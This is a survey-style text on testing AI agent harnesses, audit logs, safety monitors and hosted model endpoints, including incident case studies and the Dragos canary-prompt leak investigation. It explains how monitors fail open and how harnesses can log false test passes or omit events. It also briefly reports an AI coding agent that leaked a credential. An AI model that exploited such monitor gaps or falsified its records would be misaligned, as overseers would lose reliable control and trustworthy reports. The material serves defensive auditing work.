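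Reading a record carefully cannot replace checking it against the ledger. Dai and colleagues removed, changed or added one item in copies of 115 records and asked three language models whether each copy was genuine. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the intact ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the intact ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the intact ones. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, the first model doubted 7 of 14 records that lacked a reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones.

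The script did much better. On 122 altered records from the GPT-5.5 runs, it found 116 of the alterations, and its check for additions and changes raised no false alarms on 140 intact records. The researchers had fixed the rules before these runs, which makes this result more convincing than the one from an earlier set of 115 pairs. In that set, the script found 109 alterations but also flagged 37 intact records. After the researchers added exemptions, it flagged one.

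A record of model traffic cannot expose a false result that the model also received. Dai and colleagues changed mini-SWE-agent so that it reported failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record, so the proxy stored the same false text. The other half of the ledger contained the exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The exit code exposed the false report in all 11 runs where a test had failed and raised no alarm in 14 control runs. A harness should therefore record exit codes as well as printed output.

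The witness had low overhead. The proxy added a median of about 1.2 milliseconds per call, and the ledger needed 2.78 times the storage of the original records, or 1.08 times in its most compact form. But using the witness can change how the system under test behaves. When the researchers cut off all network access except the proxy, Aider could no longer download its list of model settings. It fell back to a limit of 4,096 output tokens, and seven runs ended after a single call, so the researchers had to repeat the test.

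A team can routinely test for the SWE-agent fault with a dummy model server that sends scripted replies, each with a distinctive marker. One reply contains a single tool call, one contains three, one has an unknown argument, and one breaks off halfway. After the run, the record should contain every marker, attributed to the right speaker, and any refusal by the harness.

### Integrity and completeness

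The usual protection against later changes to a log is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short, practically unique fingerprint. If eᵢ is the i-th entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint stored with the entry before it, the program calculates

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

and stores the result with the entry. If someone changes entry 5, its fingerprint no longer matches. If they recalculate that fingerprint, entry 6 no longer matches. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file could recalculate every later fingerprint too, so some systems use a keyed hash, which also requires a secret.

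Fernandez tested a keyed chain with 500 alterations to ten-entry logs, 100 of each of five kinds: changing a field, deleting a middle entry, swapping two entries, replacing a fingerprint, and changing a fingerprint and adjusting the next entry to match. The verifier detected all 500. The mathematics predicts this result, so the experiment mainly shows that the program implements the chain correctly.

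None of the 500 alterations removed entries from the end. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a log of 1,000 entries still verifies after someone deletes the last 100. To detect this, the verifier needs the number of entries and the latest fingerprint from a separate source. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a fingerprint of each batch of events on a public blockchain, so two organizations in a dispute can check a log without agreeing on a trusted third party. On synthetic workloads, their system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split history, and added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

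Ordinary faults can also break a chain. According to *enclawed* (2026), two writers that add entries at the same moment may both use the same previous fingerprint, and the chain then contradicts itself although nobody has tampered with it. Its logging program therefore queues simultaneous writes. The verifier in *aiAuthZ* (2026) helps engineers tell such cases apart by reporting separately whether a sequence number is missing, a link to the previous entry is wrong, or an entry's content has changed. It can still verify a log after the operator has erased old personal data, because the chain covers fingerprints of the data rather than the data itself. The verifier in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the position of the first mismatch. Testers should plant two faults in one log, since an engineer who repairs the first could easily assume that the rest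 is sound.

A hash chain protects whatever the harness writes, including false entries. Dai and colleagues gave Aider a hash chain over its own record and injected faults while it was writing. In 14 runs, Aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had not written, stating that all the tests had passed. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, while the ledger outside the harness exposed every fault.

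Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cite this result and prove a general version of it. Suppose a company says that a person approved every email its agent sent. In one history, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends a third email without approval and does not log it. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so a procedure that reads only this log cannot confirm the claim in the first without also wrongly confirming it in the second. Signatures and hash chains do not help, because they are also identical. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit and state that completeness is not a goal of their system.

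A log from the company's mail gateway could help show whether an agent's log omits an email, provided that every email passes through the gateway. Yue Zhao and colleagues describe a constructed case in which a signed agent log lists three emails and the gateway lists four. The agent might have sent the extra email, but so might a person using the same account. The gateway should therefore record which program sent each message.

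A single email is enough to refute such a claim if the agent definitely sent it and a complete list of approvals does not include it. Confirming the claim requires a record of every email.

### When a monitor cannot give a verdict

A monitor can fail even if every event reaches it intact. It may run out of time, receive a transcript it cannot read, or return a verdict that the harness cannot interpret. The tester should cause each of these failures and check what happens to the action under review.

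| Fault to inject | Valid behavior |
|---|---|
| No verdict before the time limit | The harness follows its written policy and logs that no review took place |
| A transcript with invalid Unicode, missing entries or too much text | The monitor returns an explicit error, never a verdict of "safe" |
| An empty reply, cut-off JSON or an unknown verdict | The harness treats the reply as no verdict and retries a limited number of times |
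| A verdict that belongs to another action | The harness compares identifiers and rejects the verdict |
| A monitor that restarts | The monitor goes back and reviews the events it missed |

Programmers sometimes choose a failure policy without noticing. If the harness blocks an action only when the reply contains the word "unsafe", an empty reply or an error message lets the action through. If it permits an action only when the reply is exactly "safe", an empty reply or an error message blocks the action.

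Unreadable verdicts may be too common to treat as a minor problem. Jing asked three language models to rule on 150 proposed actions, five times each. Of the 2,249 calls that finished, 85 (3.8%) returned no readable decision. At that rate, a monitor that reviews 10,000 actions a day would leave about 380 undecided. Retrying once would reduce the number to about 14 if failures were independent, but the same input may well fail again. A retry can also change the verdict. At temperature zero, the models gave the same decision all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model, so testers should send each case several times.

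The main argument for failing open is availability. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and with a fail-closed policy every agent that depends on it stops during that time. Stopping an agent can also do damage, for instance if it is halfway through moving a database. If the actions are easy to undo, the operator can let them proceed and review them afterwards.

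Failing closed is easiest to justify for payments, deletions and other irreversible actions, because a late review can only document the harm. It also makes the fault visible, since users complain when their agents stop. Under a fail-open policy, the agents seem to work normally and the monitor may stay broken for weeks. Inputs that break a monitor are also more likely than average to be unusual ones that someone should review.

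During a monitor outage, a single policy for all actions is seldom best. An operator could let an agent keep reading files, queue those events for later review, and hold anything irreversible until the monitor is working again. A monitor that receives commands only after they have run cannot stop the current command, but the harness can block the next one.

Jing's system refuses an action if a required human approval does not arrive in time. To test its other failure policies, Jing injected faults such as a corrupted policy file and a log that the system could not write to. The system failed closed in 87.5% of these tests. After a code change, the figure dropped to 81.2% because one of the injected faults no longer took effect, so its test was measuring normal operation. The system had not become less safe. Every fault-injection test should confirm that the fault occurred.

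Incomplete logs can also make a working monitor unreliable. If a rule requires an approval before each deletion, the monitor will flag approved deletions when the log omits the approval or the approval arrives after the deletion. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed old agent runs through a rule-based monitor. The logs rarely contained approvals and never timestamps, and the monitor flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

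Shah and Kathrotia compared log formats on 120 harmless runs and 120 with injected faults. With the usual fields of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing software, monitoring detected 23.3% of the faults and flagged 35.0% of the harmless runs. With a log of tool calls alone, it detected 16.7% and raised no false alarms. With their own format, which also records approvals, sources and what the harness removes from the model's context, it detected 98.3% and raised no false alarms. The comparison favors their format because they injected faults at the points it records. Still, it shows that a monitor's error rate depends heavily on which fields the log contains.

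### Test events with known content

Tests before deployment cannot show that alerts still work months later. Operators can check this by regularly sending a test event that should set off an alert. For instance, a scheduled job might make an agent write a file to a folder that exists only for this purpose, and one of the monitor's rules flags any write to that folder. The test proceeds in four steps:

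1. The job creates the event with a new identifier and notes the time.
2. The event takes the same route through the harness, collector and monitor as any other.
3. A separate program waits for the alert at its final destination, such as the on-call engineer's message queue, and checks the identifier.
4. If the alert does not arrive within five minutes, that program raises an alarm by a different route.

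If the job runs hourly, it should expose a lasting failure within about 65 minutes. A check that only confirms that the monitor is running would miss an expired password on the messaging service, just as gateway health checks miss silent failures. The operator should also send a similar but harmless event that must not cause an alert, because a monitor that flags everything would pass the first test.

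Test alerts need a clear label so that engineers do not mistake them for real incidents. But if a filter removes labeled alerts early, the test does not cover the last steps before an alert reaches a person. It makes sense to let some of them through and measure the person's response time. Testers can also send a burst of several hundred similar alerts with one different alert among them. Many alerting systems combine similar messages, and the different one should still appear separately.

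### Requirements in law and standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include many used for hiring or credit decisions, as well as AI safety components in products such as machinery. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on how a company uses it. As Yue Zhao and colleagues report, an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duty to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. The Act also requires companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

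Article 12 describes the purposes the logs must serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It does not require a second, independent log or limit how many events can be lost, so a harness with SWE-agent's fault might well satisfy its general wording.

Technical standards could add detail. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*, had reached its final draft by August 28, 2026. A European standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval at the end of September. If the European Commission formally cites such a European standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, requires audit records that reveal tampering. Yue Zhao and colleagues note that the draft's minimum fields include the requested action but not details that determine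 the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has more specific rules in SP 800-53, its catalog of security controls for federal information systems. Control AU-5 requires a system to alert named staff within a set time when logging fails, and to take further steps that the organization has chosen in advance, such as overwriting the oldest records or shutting down the system. The organization can therefore choose whether the system fails open or fails closed. Optional additions to AU-5 include a warning before storage runs out and a backup logging system.

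Control AU-9 requires organizations to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorized access, changes and deletion, and to send an alert when they detect any of these. Its optional additions include cryptographic protection and storage on a physically separate system. A tester can check alerting directly by filling the log's disk to the warning level, stopping the collector, and changing one stored entry, then measuring how long each alert takes to reach the person named in the policy.

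## Evidence from live services

Someone who rents access to a model can't read the provider's logs, restart its servers or put a dummy model behind its gateway. They can only send requests and study the replies, or wait for the provider to explain a failure. Such evidence can show that a fault affected real customers, but it seldom reveals the cause unless the provider discloses it. It also can't give an overall failure rate, because providers choose which failures to explain.

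### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

Many companies can host the same open-weight model because anyone can download the weights. In May 2026, OpenRouter's *Providers*, a public directory, listed 67 providers that a developer could reach through one gateway. A customer who picks a model by name may get compressed weights, an outdated engine or the wrong template (the markers a server puts around each message), and every reply will still look normal.

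Comparing single answers does not settle the matter, because random sampling and rounding can both change the text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole distributions of answers instead:

1. The tester collects several completions of each prompt from the endpoint, and several more from a trusted copy of the published weights.
2. For each pair of completions of the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which the two texts match.
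3. It averages these counts within the endpoint's texts (call this E), within the trusted copy's texts (T), and between the two groups (B), then calculates D = E + T − 2B.
4. To find out how large D can get by chance, it shuffles the labels "endpoint" and "trusted copy" many times and recalculates D each time. If the real D exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the tester reports a difference.

Suppose texts from the same source match at 12 positions on average. If texts from different sources also match at 12, D is 0. If they match at 9, D is 6.

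With an average of ten completions per prompt, this test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against altered models, such as compressed or fine-tuned versions. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, and the test flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had released. At a 5% threshold, chance would flag one or two of 31 correct endpoints, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. The test does not show why an endpoint differs or whether it is worse.

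Later methods need fewer requests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask the endpoint for one answer per prompt and generate many answers on a trusted copy of the model. They score all the answers and record the rank of the endpoint's answer. If the endpoint runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. The tester never has to repeat a prompt, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognize the test and send its prompts to a better model.

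*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a method that requests a single token and tracks the average log-probabilities over time. It could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method works only if the API returns log-probabilities. Comparing an endpoint only with its own past also misses any fault that was there from the start.

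With enough samples, all these tests will also flag harmless differences between types of graphics processor, so here too the tester should set the threshold by comparing correct deployments.

### Moonshot's test of tool calls

A malformed tool call can stop an agent, while a small difference in the model's text may not matter. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, released the K2 Vendor Verifier in September 2025 after users reported that its K2 model handled tools worse on some hosts than on Moonshot's own service. The verifier sends each host the same set of requests and compares the responses with those from the official service.

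One is whether the model calls a tool at all. Let TP be the number of requests on which both services call a tool, FP the number on which only the host does, and FN the number on which only the official service does. The score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

If the official service calls a tool on 500 requests and the host on 480, with 430 requests in common, then TP is 430, FP is 50, FN is 70, and F1 is about 88%. Two runs of the official service would not match perfectly either, because sampling is random, so in late 2025 Moonshot set the pass mark at 80% for the September version of K2 and at 73% for K2 Thinking, its reasoning model.

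The verifier also measures how many of the host's tool calls have arguments that fit the tool's schema, which requires no reference.

In the first results, from September 2025, Moonshot's own service ended about 520 of 2,000 requests with a tool call, and every call fit its schema. One host made fewer than 100 calls. Several others called tools about as often as Moonshot did, but around 40 of their calls broke the schema. A single overall score would have made it harder to tell hosts whose models rarely called tools from hosts whose models made invalid calls.

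Moonshot's advice to hosts suggests that the faults were in the software around the model. Moonshot told hosts to use recent versions of vLLM or SGLang, keep the identifiers of earlier tool calls in the format the model expects, and use constrained decoding for tool-call arguments. Because a host can fix each of these problems in a day, the 2025 results are weak evidence of how the same hosts perform now.

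The verifier measures similarity to Moonshot's service, so a host that corrected a mistake in that service would lose points. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades. The published code partly makes up for this, since a host that disputes its score can run the test itself.

### Anthropic's three bugs of August 2025

In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic traced several weeks of worse answers from its Claude models to three unrelated faults that overlapped.

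| Fault | Duration | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| The service sent some short requests to servers set up for a much longer context window | August 5 until a fix on September 4, which took until mid-September to reach every platform | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting on some servers gave high probabilities to very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | August 25 to September 2 | Three models, with no share published |
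| A compiler bug made the server overlook some of the most probable tokens | Late August to September 4 for Claude Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Claude Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5 and suspected for two other models, with no share published |

The misrouting grew worse on August 29, when engineers made a routine change to load balancing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", so a user's later messages tended to go to the same server. Some users therefore got many bad answers while others got none, and their reports contradicted each other.

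Anthropic's tests missed the faults for several reasons. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from a single mistake, so the scores barely changed. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different hardware.

An operator could very probably have caught the misrouting by sending labelled short requests through the production service and checking which servers answered them. This test relies on the servers' configuration, so it doesn't require judging the quality of the text. An outsider would have had little chance of catching the misrouting in early August. A sample of 250 answers would have included about two from the wrong servers, and with sticky routing, a tester with one account might have had none. In the worst hour, a sample of the same size would have included about 40.

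The corrupted tokens would have been easy to recognize with a short program that flags Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. Anthropic later added such a check to its deployment process. It did not publish how often the corruption occurred, so it is unclear how many requests the check would have needed to find it.

The compiler bug is the hardest of the three to judge. The server used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The obvious test is to compare its results with those of the exact method at many batch sizes. But the bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which unrelated operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on, so a test of that one step in isolation could have passed. Running the comparison inside the full production program would have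 had a better chance of finding the bug. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

### A harness that kept forgetting

Anthropic published another account in April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code. Two of the three causes were deliberate changes to a default setting and a prompt. The third was a fault in the software around the model. On March 26, engineers changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make it faster to resume. The program should have done this once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

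Code reviews and automated tests had not caught the bug, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. A tester could have exposed it with a dummy model server and a clock that jumps forward by an hour. The tester would then send three or four more messages and compare the outgoing requests to check that new reasoning stays in the history from one turn to the next. This test would almost certainly have caught the bug, because the fault happens every time and is visible in the request itself, but it is hard to think of an idle hour as a test input.

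### Other users' chat titles in ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and later explained that the fault lay in redis-py, an open-source library that its servers used to read from a cache. Many requests shared a small set of connections to the cache, and each connection worked like a queue:

1. The server sends request A's question to the cache over a connection.
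2. Request A is cancelled before the answer arrives.
3. The connection goes back into the shared set, with A's answer still on its way.
4. Request B takes the connection, asks its own question, and reads A's answer.

Usually A's answer had the wrong type for B, and B got an error. If the types matched, B's user saw A's data. The fault had been rare until that morning, when OpenAI made a server change that caused many more cancellations. The fault may also have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of a card number, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

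GRIEF's traces include this kind of cancellation, but a simpler test would very likely have found the fault, because the mechanism is known and does not depend on rounding or hardware. The tester gives each simulated user a distinctive word, cancels requests at every possible moment, and checks that no user receives another's word. The library's developers also needed such a test, because their first repair was incomplete and they had to release a second.

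### Faults in gateways and log stores

Gateway makers also publish incident reports. LiteLLM issued at least five in February and March 2026. In one incident, a cache closed network connections that were still in use when it discarded old entries. A tester could look for this by filling the cache while long requests are running. In another, the part of the gateway that logs safety checks copied secret headers into spending records and traces. A tester would probably have found that fault by sending a recognizable fake key in a header and searching every log for it.

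Some exposures involve no unusual input. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes a database that researchers found open to anyone on the internet, with 116 gigabytes of live logs from the AI app maker Vyro AI. The logs contained users' prompts and the tokens that keep users logged in. The logs may have been complete and unaltered, in which case a reconciliation test would have passed. One attempt to connect from outside without a password would have revealed the problem.

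Tests of a company's own software also do not cover its suppliers' systems. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied the names and email addresses of some API customers from Mixpanel, an outside analytics company. Shrivastava (2025), in *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach*, reports that no prompts or keys were exposed and that OpenAI's own systems were not involved.

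### Two million prompts with planted secrets

An outsider usually cannot tell what happens to a prompt after the reply arrives. Many providers offer Zero Data Retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request. A provider returns the same reply whether or not it keeps this promise, so none of the oracles that check replies can detect a violation.

HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, tested the promise with canaries, which are fake secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports on about two million prompts containing canaries that Dragos sent to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt had its own web links and login details, including keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. When someone used a key, Dragos could look up the prompt,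 model, gateway and privacy setting it belonged to.

KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that Moore's team also sent slightly malformed requests, because each gateway tends to wrap the error message it receives from the next system in the chain. The nested messages revealed which companies a request had passed through. The team traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

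Dragos found that attackers had stolen data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, and the attackers tried some of them within hours. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the keys appeared in tens of thousands of AWS calls. Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests as well.

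Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Working from outside the provider, Moore infers that the attackers copied requests as they entered its network. This fits the evidence well and would explain why a privacy setting gave no protection in the two other thefts, where some of the stolen requests had been marked ZDR.

Dragos also found leaks that required no break-in. On one marketplace, individuals resell access to models at low prices, and a seller can switch on logging and read whatever customers send. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on Dragos's test server. Dragos also found a gateway whose operator sent some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. The operator said it had stopped doing so.

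### What MiniMax did with the links

Dragos reported in a post that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two thirds of requests marked ZDR or "no data collection". Moore later told Reuters that the lab was MiniMax, as reported in The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*.

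The links were repeatedly opened from an internet connection in Singapore two to three days after the requests. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) gives a wider range of 40 to 130 hours. The links stayed unopened when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own servers. This comparison is the best evidence about where the data went, because it rules out the model and most of the intermediaries.

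MiniMax replied on November 24 that a security system had extracted links from messages that reached it through other providers, stored them, and opened some to check for threats. It said it had not kept whole conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the practice. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax also acknowledged that some of the affected requests were marked ZDR (zero data retention). In the requests it had checked, MiniMax found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

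This explanation accounts for most, but not all, of what Dragos saw. Twenty-four days after one request, someone posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of it. A copy of the link alone would have been enough, and MiniMax admits to having kept links, but KBY Technologies reports the post as evidence that the full prompt was stored. MiniMax's public statement did not mention the chat or address later attempts to download private code that the prompts referred to. Dragos could not tell who made those attempts.

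An opened link is generally weaker evidence than a used key, because a safety scanner might open links automatically. Dragos also recorded large American providers opening links after a request. Automatic scanning would not explain a login to an AWS account followed by an attempt to add a new user.

### The companies' replies

On November 22, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the ZDR label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. The company is adapting Dragos's method for regular use and checking whether providers forward requests to others.

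OpenRouter linked to statements from three providers. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarizes them.

| Provider | What happened, by its own account | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider downloaded samples of stored prompts | Some from June and July, for three models |
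| Phala | An attacker took over a server | Some for a DeepSeek model on October 21 and 22, possibly until November 8 |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some MiniMax requests to MiniMax's own service | May 28 to November 11 |

ENTER.CO and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* name these as the three providers that OpenRouter removed. OpenRouter had not named any by December 1. Dragos has not named the three providers where it found thefts either, and nobody has confirmed that the two groups are the same. Novita, for example, describes a mistake rather than a theft.

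Novita's routing mistake lasted more than five months. Customers received valid answers from the model they had asked for, so a test of whether two endpoints serve the same model could have passed the whole time. A canary was much more likely to expose the fault, because the two routes treated links in a prompt differently.

### How far a canary test reaches

A used canary proves that someone read the prompt, but a thief may also read it and leave the canary unused, either to keep the data for later or because they want business documents and not AWS keys. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that some of Dragos's links were opened months after a single request, so a test that ends after a week would miss such cases.

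Spreading canaries over time matters more than sending a large number. If a thief copies one request in 1,000 at random and tries every key, 3,000 canaries give a 95% chance of at least one alarm. But the thieves in the largest case copied every request only during a few short periods, so 3,000 canaries sent on a day when they weren't copying would have revealed nothing. A customer who wants to check a provider should therefore send a few canaries every hour for months.

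Dragos's figures also do not measure how common theft is among providers, because it has not published a list of every company it tested and its method detects a theft only when someone uses the bait.

### Permission to test a live service

Most of this outside evidence comes from ordinary requests. A tester who compares two endpoints or counts tool calls uses a service much as any customer would, although some contracts restrict automated use or the publication of benchmarks. Fuzzing differs because the tester is trying to make the service fail. The single vLLM request for a huge number of completions would have stopped the server for everyone sharing it.

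In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalizes unauthorized access to computers and intentional damage to them, which can include making a service unavailable. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorized acts that impair a computer, even if the person was only reckless. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue testers or close their accounts.

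Providers' terms commonly forbid attempts to disrupt a service or get around its limits. Many providers invite researchers to report security flaws and promise not to take legal action over research that follows their rules, but those rules often exclude tests that could overload the service. Permission from a gateway's operator does not necessarily cover the companies that run the models. A gateway may send requests to dozens of these companies from one address, and the tester may not know which one will receive a malformed request.

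Written permission should specify the endpoints and accounts, the dates, the maximum request rate, and a person who can stop the test at any time. It should also specify what the tester should do if they receive another customer's data. The safest rule is to stop immediately, keep only what the operator needs to find the fault, and report the fault privately.

A tester without permission to fuzz a live service can run the same open-source engine on rented hardware and fuzz that copy. A provider can also set aside a deployment for testing, with no other customers on it. Both protect the public, but they can miss faults that arise only in the real service. Anthropic's misrouting, for example, depended on a mixture of server types and a load-balancing change that a single test server would not have had.
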